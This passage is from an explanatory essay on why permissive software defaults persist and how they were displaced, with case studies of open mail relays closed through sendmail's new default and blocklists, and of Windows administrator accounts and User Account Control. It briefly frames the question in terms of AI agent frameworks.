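# How permissive software defaults were displaced, and what might change the defaults of AI agents

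## What a permissive default is and why it lasts

A software default is the setting a program has until someone changes it, such as the search engine already chosen in a new browser. Most defaults are matters of convenience, but some decide who can access what. A permissive default grants access or power that most users do not need and others can abuse. For example, a file-sharing program might, once installed, open every folder on the disk to anyone on the same network. A protective default refuses access or power until someone deliberately grants it, so the same program would open nothing until its owner picked a folder. Both versions can do the same things, but a person who never opens the settings menu would share every folder with the first version and none with the second.

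Permissive defaults used to be common. Mail servers forwarded strangers' mail, programs on Windows PCs ran with administrator privileges, databases accepted connections without a password, and thousands of devices shipped with the same password. Those defaults have since given way to stricter ones, some more completely than others, and AI agents now raise the same problem. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or sending messages. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the agent framework, gives it tools, credentials and permissions and determines which actions run without approval, so the defaults that matter are the framework's.

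### Fail-safe defaults and least privilege

The case against permissive defaults dates back to 1975, when *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, listed fail-safe defaults among eight principles for designing protection into computers. Under this principle, a designer should start from no access and list the conditions that allow it, instead of starting from open access and listing what to block. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* gives a shop's emergency exit as a physical example. Outsiders cannot come in through it, and people inside may use it only in an emergency.

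Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons for denying access by default. The first is that the designer of a large system will fail to think properly about some objects, and it is safer if those are closed. The second is that an error in a list of permissions tends to lock out someone who should have access and who soon complains, while an error in a list of exclusions tends to let in someone who shouldn't have access, which nobody notices in normal use. Permissive defaults survive largely because nobody reports access they never use.

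Least privilege, also on the list, means that a program or user should have only the permissions its task needs. It limits the damage an accident or error can do, and it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege. It is easy to confuse with fail-safe defaults. Suppose a program can do nothing until its user clicks "allow", and then gets control of the whole machine. It satisfies fail-safe defaults but badly violates least privilege.

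Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for the permissive defaults the industry later shipped. Saltzer and Schroeder credited fail-safe defaults to a suggestion from 1965, and they remarked that many of the most widely used commercial systems of their day could not stop a determined user from reading everything. They also asked that protection be easy enough to apply routinely and correctly, which has proved hard to achieve.

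### Why permissive defaults last

Few people change settings, and some of the best evidence for this comes from outside security. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment on American desktop users, nearly all of whom searched with Google. They offered one group $10 to make Bing the default for two days, and 81% accepted. After that, those who accepted received no instructions or further money and could go back to Google at any time. A week after the switch, 66% of them were still using Bing, and after two months 46% were.

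Among those who stayed with Bing, 38% told an exit survey that they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. Very roughly, then, one in five of the people who took the money for a two-day switch were still using Bing two months later through inattention. When Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to the data, they estimated that the cost of switching was negligible but that 34% of users were persistently inattentive. If that carries over to security settings, a clearer menu will not help much, because the people who most need it are not looking at it.

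The participants were better educated and better paid than American adults in general, and the experiment covered only desktop browsers. A search engine is also an easy default to notice, because its users see it every time they search. The owner of a router may never see its security settings.

The evidence for routers is weaker because it comes from surveys. *Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes* (Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 392 people, most of them in mainland China, and 60.6% said they mostly accept the defaults. Some did not understand the jargon, some thought the settings were good enough, and some just wanted to get online. Technical knowledge helped only partly. In the Chinese-language survey, 33% of respondents with an IT background gave haste as their reason, compared with 15% of the rest. Ye and colleagues estimate that 91% of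 their respondents' routers run on default settings, assuming that technicians leave the defaults unchanged.

Surveys differ on how many people change their router's administrator password. Of the Chinese-language respondents who owned a router and had configured it themselves, 86% had changed it. But ISPreview's *Survey Claims Half of UK Broadband Users Leave Routers Open to Cyberattack* (2025) reports a poll of 3,242 British internet users in which more than 80% had kept the factory administrator credentials. Part of the gap is probably because the two figures cover different groups. Among Chinese-language respondents whose router came from an internet provider and was set up by a technician, only 40% had changed the password.

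*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) argues that users who ignore security advice are making a rational choice rather than being lazy. The advice protects them from direct losses that are generally small, and the effort of following it is a greater burden than those losses.

The most obvious reason for makers to leave a program open is that it then works the first time someone tries it. Ross Anderson explained the commercial reasons in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). A program is worth more to each user when more people use it, extra copies cost almost nothing to make, and switching to another product is expensive. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so entering early matters a great deal. Vendors also have to win over application developers, and mandatory security makes those developers' work harder. Anderson summed up the resulting attitude as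 "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considered it perfectly rational.

Buyers also do not reward a vendor for making a safer product, because people who cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one will not pay extra for it. Anderson compared this to the market for used cars, where sellers of good cars withdraw because buyers will pay only an average price. A protective default is even harder to sell, because the buyer notices its inconvenience in the first ten minutes and never sees the attack it prevented.

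Anderson's account implies that a vendor might tighten its settings once it has won the market. But by then, other people have written software that relies on the open settings, and tightening them will break that software.

The remaining reason is that the harm often falls on people who had no part in the decision, which economists call an externality. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's example of attacks in which thousands of hijacked computers flood a website with traffic. A computer's owner might happily spend $100 on software to protect the machine but would hardly spend $1 to stop it being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft, so websites go down even though each owner acts sensibly.

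Those dollar figures are only illustrative, but Anderson had firmer evidence from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less, even though they spent less on security. The four countries differ in many other ways, but it is hard to explain why the banks that spent more had more fraud unless they lacked a reason to spend the money well.

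The externality argument applies more strongly to some permissive defaults than to others. A setting that exposes the owner's own files hurts the owner, who then has a motive to fix it. A setting that lets attackers use the owner's machine may do the owner no noticeable harm, so if the argument is right, that default will last until someone else intervenes.

Shipping the safe setting may not be enough, because inattention may not keep it in place as well as it keeps a permissive one. Willis (2014), a law professor writing about tracking on the web, argued that defaults that allow tracking are likely to be too sticky, in Willis's terms, and defaults that forbid it too slippery. Software has a similar problem, which follows from Saltzer and Schroeder's point about mistakes. People notice a refusal, usually halfway through a task, and the quickest way past it may be to grant everything.

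### What "displaced" can mean

When people say that a bad default is gone, they may mean that new copies of the program ship with a safer setting, that the copies already in use (the installed base) have become safer, or that the harm has fallen. Any of these can happen without the others.

New copies can improve while old ones stay as they were. *Not All ISPs Equally Secure Home Users*, a study of 7,847 wireless access points in Leeds, found significant differences in security between internet providers and put them down partly to the providers' upgrade policies. BT, the largest provider, had more access points using an encryption method that cryptographers had already broken than most of its rivals did. If owners replace a fifth of all copies each year, about half the original copies (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51) still have the old setting three years after the maker fixes it. Rapid growth can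 hide this slow replacement, because when sales double the number of copies in use, the share with the old setting halves even if no old copy has been fixed.

The defaults in a new copy also depend on who distributed it. Many people get software from a redistributor, meaning anyone who repackages it with their own settings, such as makers of container images, cloud templates and tutorials. Even after the original maker restricts a default, a popular template can make it permissive again.

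Installed copies of a program can become safer without any change by its maker, if administrators tighten the setting by hand or network operators block outside access to it. Harm can fall even when no copy has changed, because attackers have found easier targets. Harm can also persist after most copies are safe. If the number of vulnerable machines falls from a million to fifty thousand, attackers who need to hijack ten thousand can still find enough.

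Each claim needs its own evidence. Release notes and a fresh installation show what new copies do. To study the installed base, researchers can scan the internet and count exposed instances, meaning running copies that anyone online can reach. Harm is the hardest to measure because it depends on what attackers do as well as on the setting.

### The five levers and the evidence for them

A lever is a pressure that can change a default. Five of them matter here:

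- Refusal by others: operators of other systems decline to deal with any system that keeps the permissive setting, so its owner loses a connection they need.
- Change by a platform's owner: the company or project that controls a platform changes the setting for everyone who uses it or builds on it, and takes the complaints when older software breaks.
- Mass attack: attackers exploit the setting on so many copies that owners or makers close it to stop the losses.
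- Liability: an injured party or a regulator makes the maker or operator pay for harm after it has happened, and the prospect of paying gives others a reason to change the setting.
- Legal prohibition: a law forbids selling a product with the setting, whether or not anyone has come to harm.

Refusal and liability both put a burden back on someone who had been avoiding it. Varian's remedy for the flooding attacks, for example, was to charge the operators of the networks the traffic came from, who would then press their customers to install defences or supply the defences themselves. A platform owner's change or a legal prohibition can work without any effort from users, so users who do nothing then get the safer setting. Whether a mass attack displaces a permissive default depends on who gets hurt. If attackers wipe the owner's data, the owner has a strong reason to act, but if they quietly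 use the machine to attack somebody else, the harm still falls on people other than the owner.

If a lever caused a change, the change should come fairly soon after the lever was applied. For a law, the time should be measured from when makers learn that it is coming, since they may comply before it takes effect. Timing alone is weak evidence, though, because a wave of attacks can bring bad press, lawsuits and draft legislation all at once, and any of them could have caused the change.

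A better comparison is with products that the lever did not affect. Network Law Review's *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* describes one from the American government's antitrust case against Microsoft in the late 1990s. Internet Explorer's share rose from 20% to 90% at internet providers that had agreed to distribute it as the default browser, and from 20% to 30% at other providers. If the second group shows roughly what would have happened anyway, the difference suggests that the agreements added about 60 percentage points. But providers chose whether to sign, and those that did may already have differed from the rest. Allcott and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning people to groups at random. Real levers, such as lawsuits against software companies, are not assigned at random, so comparisons of their effects will always be rougher.

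Finally, statements by the people who made the change are the most direct evidence of motive, but also the easiest to distort, since a company would rather say it acted out of concern for customers than because it was threatened with a fine. A note that engineers wrote for one another when they changed the setting deserves more weight than a press release, and so does an admission that embarrasses the company.

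## Open mail relays and refusal by other mail operators

An open relay is a mail server that accepts a message from anyone and delivers it to anyone. Normally a message passes through two servers. The sender's program sends it to the server of the sender's employer or internet provider, and that server delivers it to the recipient's server. Each server serves either the sender or the recipient. An open relay also carries mail when neither person is one of its users, so a person in Ohio could use a dentist's server in Sweden to send a message to someone in Texas.

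Lindberg's *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs* (1999) gives a rule for closing a relay. The server accepts a message only if the recipient's domain (the part of the address after the @) is one of its own, or if the server's owner has authorized the connecting machine to send through it. It refuses everything else, which makes the rule a fail-safe default in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. The rule ignores the return address because anyone can forge one.

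For years most mail servers were open relays, and their owners had good reasons. In a letter published in McCullagh's *Politech members reply to John Gilmore on spam and censorship* (2002), long-time internet user Bill Stewart called open relays a community service from the days when connections were patchy and several incompatible mail systems were in use. Spamhaus, an organization that tracks spammers, adds in *The return of the open relays* (2013) that administrators left relays open so people could still send mail when their own server was down. In Salon's *A spam cop goes AWOL* (2001), a Canadian spam fighter remembered a time when running a closed server got you odd looks. Abuse was rare then, so the open relay became a permissive default in the sense used here only when spammers began exploiting it.

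Around 1997, a company called Cyber Promotions was sending huge numbers of advertisements from its own servers, and administrators around the world began blocking its addresses. According to Spamhaus, it then started sending through other companies' servers without asking them. This hid where the mail came from and was cheap. Poulsen (2001), in *Verio gags EFF founder over spam*, reported that a relay could multiply the number of messages a spammer sent at once, sometimes a thousandfold, and the relay's owner paid for the extra traffic.

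Relay owners could suffer badly. Spamhaus describes companies whose servers were so full of junk that they could not send or receive their own mail, and administrators who spent hours cleaning up. But much of the harm fell on those who received the spam. Lindberg calculated that one 10-kilobyte message to 10,000 customers of the same internet provider took up 100 megabytes, so 40 such mailings would fill a good disk of the time. Because of this externality, an owner whose relay carried only a little spam might not notice any harm.

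### How a blocklist works

In 1997 two internet engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, began keeping a list of addresses that had sent them spam. Other operators wanted to use it, and the list became known as the Realtime Blackhole List, or RBL. Rand and Vixie soon distributed it through the domain name system (DNS), which computers already used to turn names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Levine (2010), in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*, describes how a receiving server uses such a list:

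1. A server with the address 192.0.2.99 connects and tries to deliver a message.
2. The receiving server reverses the four numbers and adds the name of the blocklist, which gives 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com.
3. It looks up that name in the DNS, as a browser would look up a website.
4. If the name does not exist, the address is not on the list and the receiving server takes the message.
5. If the name exists, the lookup returns a dummy address, usually 127.0.0.2, which simply means "listed". The receiving server rejects the message, often with a line of text from the list that gives the reason.

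The check requires one small lookup, and an administrator can turn it on by naming the list in the server's settings. The server then rejects all mail from a listed address, so the relay owner's own mail bounces along with the spam, and the owner learns from the bounce that something is wrong. Stewart considered this much better than silently deleting the mail, which leaves honest senders unaware that there is a problem to fix.

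Blocklists had very different rules for listing open relays. The Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), which ran the RBL, gave owners a chance to close a relay before listing it. Alan Brown, who ran the ORBS list in New Zealand, searched the internet for open relays and listed them at once, even if no spammer had ever used them.

How hard a listing hits depends on how many recipients use the list. Suppose a company sends 50,000 legitimate messages a year, and each one that bounces costs it 20 cents in phone calls and lost business. Spam passing through its open relay costs it another $1,000 a year. Closing the relay would cost $2,000, mostly for new software and for giving travelling staff another way to send mail. (All these numbers are invented.) If a blocklist includes the relay, and a share *s* of the company's messages go to servers that use the list, then keeping the relay open for a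 year costs:

$1,000 + (*s* × 50,000 × $0.20) = $1,000 + $10,000*s*

| Share of messages going to servers that use the list | Cost of staying open for a year | Cost of closing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $2,000 | Stay open |
| 5% | $1,500 | $2,000 | Stay open |
| 10% | $2,000 | $2,000 | No difference |
| 30% | $4,000 | $2,000 | Close |

This calculation leaves out the harm to the people who receive the spam, but even a selfish owner closes the relay once the share passes 10%. The share can grow without anyone organizing it, because each operator who joins gets less spam. When a list called ORBZ shut down in March 2002, a Texas internet provider that had relied on it told Wagner (2002), in *ORBZ Demise Resurrects Spam Debate*, that spam was flooding its servers within a day.

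Real listings could hurt much more than the 10% in the example. Al Iverson, who founded one of the early relay blocklists, wrote in Spam Resource's *Blast from the past* that in 1999 an RBL listing made 30% to 40% of a sender's mail bounce. In 2000 the polling company Harris Interactive sued MAPS over a listing that, according to InternetNews' *Anti-Spam Organization Vows to Fight Lawsuit*, cut it off from about 2.7 million of its 6.6 million panel members, or 41%. MAPS had listed Harris for its mailing practices, not for an open relay, but a listing has the same effect on a sender in either case.

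A minority of operators could cause these losses. In 2002, a MAPS director told Wagner that more internet providers still went without a blocklist than used one. A few very large providers mattered most. Harris's vice president told Naraine (2000), in *Jabs Traded, Slugfest Ends*, that the company could reach 98.3% of its panel after AOL and Microsoft stopped blocking its mail.

### How quickly relays closed

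The best series of measurements comes from the Internet Mail Consortium, a trade association. In *Allowing Relaying in SMTP*, Hoffman (2002) reports five surveys, each of 500 randomly chosen mail servers. A test program connected to each server from outside and tried to send a message through it to another outside address. Hoffman counted a server as an open relay only if the message arrived.

| Survey | Refused when given the recipient's address | Delivered the message |
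|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 36.4% | 51.8% |
| July 1998 | 52.0% | 36.4% |
| July 1999 | 71.0% | 17.6% |
| January 2001 | 81.4% | 6.4% |
| August 2002 | 90.8% | 0.4% |

The last figure represents two servers out of 500. Fourteen others accepted the message in August 2002 but never delivered it, so a test that counted accepted messages as relayed would have given 3.2%.

Hoffman's sample was biased because he drew it from the domains of people who subscribed to the consortium's own mailing lists, and they probably knew more about mail than most. The true share of open relays was therefore probably higher in every survey. The decline is more certain, because separate tests also found one. The security firm NTA Monitor found that 91% of the British corporate mail servers it tested in 1997 were open to relaying, and LinuxSecurity reports that the figure in a later survey was 1%.

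Yet Spamhaus estimates that there were between 200,000 and 250,000 active open relays in 2002, and says the number had grown through 2001. The share of mail servers that were open relays could have fallen while their number rose if the total number of servers grew fast enough. To use invented numbers, if the share fell from 40% to 5% while the total grew from 500,000 servers to 4 million, the number of open relays would stay at 200,000, and faster growth would raise it.

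Growth cannot be the whole explanation. If 0.4% of all mail servers were open relays, 225,000 open relays would imply about 56 million mail servers. Even if sampling error had hidden a true rate of 1.4%, there would have been 16 million, which is probably still too many for 2002. More likely, the surveys and the count covered different machines. Hoffman tested only servers that received mail for somebody's address. That sample would exclude a forgotten office computer running unused mail software, but a spammer scanning the internet would find it.

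Blocklists could also overstate the number of open relays. Redmond Channel Partner's *open relay database ceases as spammers evolve* (2006) reports that the Open Relay Database listed about 225,000 servers when it closed in December 2006. Some of those entries were probably out of date, because owners usually had to ask for removal. According to Spamhaus, spammers had largely lost interest in relays by the time the database closed.

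### What closed them

From January 1998 to January 2001, the share of open relays fell steadily, halving about once a year. Starting from 51.8%, halving every twelve months would give 36.6%, 18.3% and 6.5% on the dates of the next three surveys, which found 36.4%, 17.6% and 6.4%. No single event obviously changed the rate of decline, so the causes have to be distinguished by date and by what people said at the time.

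The most important software change came on May 19, 1998. Sendmail's *8.9.0 RELEASE NOTES* (1998) announced that the mail program would no longer relay for outsiders by default, and an owner who wanted the old behaviour had to switch on a feature named "promiscuous_relay". The change mattered because sendmail ran on 75% of the internet's mail servers, according to a magazine estimate cited by Rolinson (1998).

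But the share had fallen by 15 percentage points between January and July 1998, and the new version was available for only the last two of those six months. Some owners must already have been closing relays, which they could do in the previous version, 8.8, with add-on rules that were hard to configure. According to Salon, administrators had begun closing relays by the mid-1990s, before blocklists existed, so the direct harm spam did to owners accounts for part of the fall.

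The new default also took time to reach people who got sendmail with their operating system. In February 1999, nine months after the release, Rupp (1999) pointed out on a NetBSD mailing list that sendmail 8.8.8 still let anyone relay mail, and that the next NetBSD release needed to include a newer version.

That same month, Lindberg's recommendations appeared as RFC 2505, in the series in which internet engineers publish standards and advice. The RFC required mail software to be able to refuse unauthorized relaying. Sendmail had already gone further by making refusal the default. The RFC came too late to have started the decline, but it may have influenced makers of other mail programs.

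Blocklists were active throughout the period, and there is direct testimony that they changed behaviour. Stewart recalled that the internet provider Netcom was blocklisted for its open relays, and eventually closed them and got off the list. Spamhaus describes the same sequence as typical, in which recipients rejected a server owner's legitimate mail, and the owner upgraded the server and then asked for removal. Spamhaus runs blocklists and so has an interest in this account, but Stewart was complaining about blocklists.

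Shein (2000), who ran an internet provider, doubted that blocklists worked and compared them to fighting a mosquito-borne virus with a flyswatter. Shein counted about 1,000 open relays a day being used against the provider. That count is consistent with Hoffman's low percentages, because even a small share of a large and growing number of servers gave spammers enough relays.

The effect of blocklists is hard to separate from that of the new default, partly because upgrading to sendmail 8.9 both closed the owner's relay and, through built-in support for the RBL, made it easier to refuse mail from other people's. New closed servers also lower the share of open relays even if nobody fixes an old one. The number of open relays reportedly kept growing until 2001, so the new default may explain most of the fall in their share up to then.

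Blocklists are a more plausible explanation for what followed. Between January 2001 and August 2002 the share fell from 6.4% to 0.4%, much faster than before, and in 2002 the number of relays stopped growing and then began to fall. A new default does not change a server that nobody upgrades, so something must have pushed owners of old servers to act. ORBS and ORBZ shut down during those months, but other lists kept operating, so the pressure did not depend on any one list.

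Governments acted after most of the decline in open relays had happened. In 2003 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and its partners identified 1,000 potential open relays and sent a letter, translated into 11 languages, asking organizations to close them. In January 2004 the FTC and 36 agencies in 26 countries began Operation Secure Your Server, sending letters to tens of thousands of owners of possible open relays and similar machines. The letters urged owners to act but threatened no penalty. Some were also out of date. Edwards (2004), who managed the abuse team at the internet provider Easynet, received an FTC notice in May 2003 about a relay that had been closed a year earlier.

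### John Gilmore's relay

John Gilmore, who co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, kept his mail relay at toad.com open on purpose. He told Poulsen in 2001 that friends relied on it when they travelled, because their own providers' anti-spam rules stopped them from sending mail from unfamiliar places. He said he shut down spammers when he noticed them. He compared the campaign against open relays to airport security checks, which he thought burdened innocent people without solving the problem.

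In early 2001 someone used Gilmore's open relay to advertise spamming services, and the anti-spam company SpamCop forwarded a complaint to his internet provider, Verio. Verio's terms of use prohibited open relays. When Gilmore refused to close his, Verio blocked outgoing mail from his network. Gilmore called this censorship and argued that a provider should carry its customers' traffic regardless of its content. He later made an antitrust argument, quoted by Iverson, that companies with market power are illegally refusing to deal if they blacklist everyone who won't accept their terms.

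His broadest principle was that no anti-spam measure should block a message that is not spam. Blocklists break this rule by design, because they rely on bounced legitimate mail to put pressure on the server's owner.

In 2002, McCullagh published letters answering Gilmore. William Allen Simpson, who ran a small network, wrote that carrying unwanted messages had cost about $16,000 of a $60,000 budget, and that lists of open relays helped reduce that cost. John Mozena, an anti-spam campaigner, argued that a server's owner may refuse mail for any reason, and that free speech rights restrain governments, not private companies. Rik van Riel wrote that Gilmore's freedom to speak did not oblige others to listen. Iverson later added that travellers no longer needed open relays, because they could log in to their own provider's server from anywhere.

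Gilmore's relay did less harm than most. A defender on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, said in 2004 that it was a very old machine with deliberate delays, so it was hardly worth a spammer's time. But *Worm uses John Gilmore's open relay at toad.com to reproduce* (McCullagh, 2002) passed on a report that a self-spreading program contained the server's address, and Iverson found signs that spammers were still using the relay in 2006.

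Blocklists sometimes harmed innocent people. Salon reports that Brown listed servers whose owners blocked the ORBS tests, even without evidence that they were open relays. In May 2001 a New Zealand court ordered him to remove one company's servers from the list, and ORBS disappeared about a week later. In 2000 Stephen Moshier complained on a mailing list for developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, that a dispute between ORBS and his internet provider was stopping his mail. He could not switch providers because his apparently had a monopoly on broadband in his neighbourhood.

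The Berkman Center's *IS99 Class 10*, notes from a 1999 Harvard class with Vixie as a guest, records a debate about blocklists. The law professor David Post defended them as voluntary shunning, milder than a law that could seize someone's assets. MIT's network manager replied that providers subscribe to a list and then impose it on their customers. Most of the law students thought private blocklists were not accountable enough. Vixie conceded that the project sounded pretty bad when viewed objectively, but considered it necessary because some providers would not shut down spammers.

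I think the critics had the stronger case against ORBS, and the weaker one against lists that acted on evidence and gave notice.

### What happened to spam

Spam increased even as open relays were closed. Hoffman noted that a typical user received considerably more spam in August 2002 than in January 2001, although the share of open relays had dropped from 6.4% to 0.4%. Hoffman concluded that the amount of spam was unrelated to the number of relays, but the figures don't establish this, because spam might have grown even faster if the relays had stayed open. Lindberg had warned in 1999 that if 99% of servers refused to relay, spammers would use the other 1% or connect directly to recipients.

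Many spammers moved to open proxies, which pass on internet traffic for strangers much as relays pass on mail, and then in 2003 to PCs they controlled through viruses. InternetNews' *Record Broken* reported that 82% of American email was spam and quoted an analyst's estimate that 70% of spam went through open proxies. Some of those proxies also had permissive defaults. In *open proxy problem*, Joe St Sauver describes testing a commercial device that had no access controls. The vendor said customers would always put it behind a firewall, but they did not always do so.

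Open relays made a partial comeback. Spamhaus recorded about 4,000 of them in 2012 and 2013, and spammers were finding at least 10 to 20 new ones a day. Most arose where a company had placed a security device in front of a properly closed mail server. The server was set up to relay mail from machines on its own network, so when the device accepted an outsider's message and passed it along, the server treated it as local mail and sent it on. The two machines together formed an open relay even though each could look safe when tested alone. By then most blocklists devoted to relays had shut down, and Spamhaus had to find the new relays by hand.

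### When refusal works

Refusal can change a default only if other operators can identify the offender. This was easy with mail because a receiving server knows the address of the machine connecting to it, and anyone could test whether that machine relayed mail for strangers.

For refusal to work, it must also do little harm to the operators who refuse. The lookup took almost no effort, but refusing a server's mail meant losing wanted messages too, and with large senders the loss was too great. Companies that used ORBS made an exception for MIT when it was on the list. Spammers later sent their mail through the servers of big internet providers. InternetNews' *Experts Clarify ISP Spam Threat* says AOL reported that more than 90% of its incoming spam arrived this way. Nobody could block those providers entirely without cutting off millions of ordinary customers.

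Finally, the offender has to feel the loss and care about it more than about keeping the setting. A business that depended on email usually did. A Korean school that never wrote to anyone in America would lose nothing if every American provider blocked it, and Stewart mentioned Korean elementary schools as a familiar source of spam. Gilmore felt the loss and accepted it, and in *Update on filtered list posts* (2020) was still describing toad.com as a "multi-decade victim of anti-spam filters".

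## Administrator accounts on Windows and change by the platform's owner

Nobody owned email, so mail operators had to put pressure on relay owners one server at a time. Microsoft owns Windows, and when it changes a setting in a new version, every new copy of that version has the change. In the 2000s it used this power against one of its own permissive defaults, the administrator account that most home users used for everything.

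An administrator can change anything on a Windows PC. They can install software for everyone, load drivers, open other people's files and switch off the firewall. Someone with a standard account can run programs and change their own files and preferences, but not the system or other accounts. A program normally gets the rights of the person who starts it, so a card game or a virus in an email attachment can disable the antivirus software if an administrator opens it.

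On Windows XP, released in 2001, the first account had full administrator rights. Without an administrator, nobody could install or repair anything on a PC, and most home PCs had only one account. Fathi, the vice president in charge of the core of Windows, reported in *User Account Control*, a 2008 post on Microsoft's engineering blog, that 75% of PCs had a single account with full administrator privileges. Fathi added that people also want to feel in control of their own computers.

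### Why users could not simply give up their rights

People could create a standard account on XP, but many programs then stopped working properly. Russinovich explained in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* (2009) that developers had often made their programs depend on administrator rights without meaning to. Such a program typically saved its settings in a part of the registry (Windows' central store of settings) shared by the whole computer, when it could have used the user's own part. As a result, only administrators could save the program's settings.

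Windows itself had similar faults. A standard user on XP could not even view the time zone in the clock's control panel, because Microsoft had not separated changing the time, which can affect security, from changing how the clock displays it. According to Russinovich, fixing that one fault let many companies give standard accounts to employees who travelled.

Users stayed administrators because their programs required it, and developers kept writing such programs because their customers were administrators. To use made-up numbers, suppose a developer has 100,000 customers, of whom 2,000 use standard accounts, and repairing the program would cost more than those 2,000 bring in. It makes sense for the developer to leave the program alone and for those customers to go back to administrator accounts, but the next developer then has even less reason to fix its own program.

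People used administrator accounts even though Windows offered an alternative. Fathi pointed out that Windows NT, the line of Windows that included XP, had always offered standard accounts, and companies commonly gave them to their staff. At home, where no IT department chose the account type, having the option made very little difference.

### The worms and the Gates memo

A series of worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, badly damaged Microsoft's reputation. Code Red and Nimda spread in 2001, Slammer and Blaster in 2003, and Sasser in 2004. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's employees a memo on "trustworthy computing", telling them to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted.

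Most of the worms did not rely on administrator rights. Code Red, Slammer, Blaster and Sasser broke in through services that ran in the background, without anyone opening a file, so they would also have infected the computer of a careful person using a standard account. The worms and the memo made Microsoft more willing to accept inconvenience for the sake of security, but the specific case against administrator accounts had more to do with malware that people ran themselves, and with money. Fathi noted that companies whose staff cannot change the system get fewer calls to the help desk.

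### How User Account Control works

Microsoft's answer was User Account Control, which arrived with Windows Vista in January 2007. The first account on a Vista PC still belongs to the administrators, but its programs no longer start with administrator rights. Fathi and Russinovich describe the process, which goes roughly like this:

1. When the user signs in, Windows creates two security tokens. A token is a record, attached to a running program, of what that program may do. One of the two carries full administrator rights and the other only standard rights.
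2. Windows starts the user's programs with the standard token.
3. If the user installs software or opens a program that requests administrator rights, Windows switches to a "secure desktop", which shows a greyed-out picture of the screen with a prompt on top. Ordinary programs cannot draw on this desktop, so malware cannot disguise the prompt or fake the publisher's name on it.
4. If the user approves, Windows starts that one program with the full token. Someone with a standard account sees a similar prompt but has to supply an administrator's password.
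5. If an old program tries to save settings in a shared part of the system without requesting the rights to do so, Windows redirects the write to a private copy in the user's own area. The program carries on as if it had succeeded.

Vista had a fail-safe default but only a rough version of least privilege, because a program that needed administrator rights for one small task got all of them once the user clicked to approve it.

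Russinovich wrote that the prompt's main purpose was convenience, though many people took it for a barrier against malware. Without it, people would have had to switch to an administrator account for every administrative task, and he expected most to switch once and stay there. Developers would then have gone on writing software for users with administrator rights.

Microsoft originally wanted the line between the two tokens to be a security boundary, a barrier that malware could not cross, but it dropped this goal to preserve usability and compatibility with old programs. Both tokens belonged to the same account and shared its files and settings, so malware running with standard rights could tamper with something that an approved program would later load. Russinovich noted that malware with only standard rights could also steal or delete all the user's data and make the PC part of a botnet,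 a network of hijacked computers.

### What Microsoft measured

Fathi published figures from users who had agreed to send Microsoft data about how they used Windows. In these figures, a session is the time from logging on to logging off, up to a maximum of one day. Service Pack 1 was the first large update to Vista.

| Measure | Early Vista | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Different programs and tasks causing prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 (August 2008) |
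| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% (Service Pack 1) |
| Windows' own components among the 50 most frequent causes | 17 | 29 (Service Pack 1) |
| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% (Service Pack 1) |

The number of programs and tasks causing prompts fell by 78%, which Fathi attributed to developers updating their software. The true improvement may have been smaller. The first count covers Vista's first several months and the second uses data for August 2008. Fathi did not say whether the two periods were equally long or covered the same number of PCs, and a longer period would include more programs that people rarely use. He also acknowledged that people install more software and change more settings when a PC is new, so prompts would have become rarer as PCs aged even if developers had changed nothing.

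Ageing PCs are a less obvious explanation for the third row, where Windows' own components rose from 17 to 29 of the 50 most frequent causes of prompts and everything else fell from 33 to 21. One would expect that shift if outside developers were fixing their programs faster than Microsoft was fixing Windows. Windows still caused about 40% of all prompts. Microsoft's other products caused some too, and one reader of its blog complained that a 2005 edition of Visual Studio, its tool for developers, triggered them.

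The results were worse for users. In a Microsoft lab study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. Fathi worried that people were approving prompts out of habit.

The approval rate is weaker evidence of that than it looks. Most prompts appear because the user has just chosen to install or change something, so even a perfectly attentive person would approve nearly all of them. The 13% is stronger evidence, though it was partly due to poorly written prompts. When Microsoft tested new designs that named the file's origin and asked a clearer question, 83% of participants could explain the prompt, but that is easier than recognizing malware behind one.

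### The retreat in Windows 7

Users told Microsoft that they resented the prompts, which made them confirm what they had just told the computer to do. Apple mocked the feature in a television advertisement. One of the few favorable comments Fathi quoted came from a parent who liked that it made the children ask for a password.

For Windows 7, released in 2009, Microsoft replaced Vista's on-off choice with four settings, which Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* set out that January. The strictest kept Vista's behaviour and the loosest turned the feature off. The new default still produced a prompt when an outside program wanted administrator rights, but no longer when the user changed most of Windows' own settings. (The remaining choice was the same as the default except that the prompt appeared on the ordinary desktop.)

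*Update on UAC*, a February 2009 post by DeVaan, describes a trial behind the decision. Microsoft gave half the testers the Vista setting and half the new one. People became irritated once they saw more than two prompts in a session, which happened in 15% of sessions with the Vista setting and 4% with the new one. Microsoft found no meaningful difference between the two groups in how often its Defender software removed malware.

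Windows 7 manages this by silently giving some programs administrator rights, which Microsoft calls auto-elevation. According to Russinovich, the program must carry the digital signature that Microsoft reserves for parts of Windows, sit in a folder that standard users cannot modify, and be marked as eligible by Microsoft. Microsoft excluded the command prompt because other developers could have used it to run their own scripts with full rights instead of fixing their programs.

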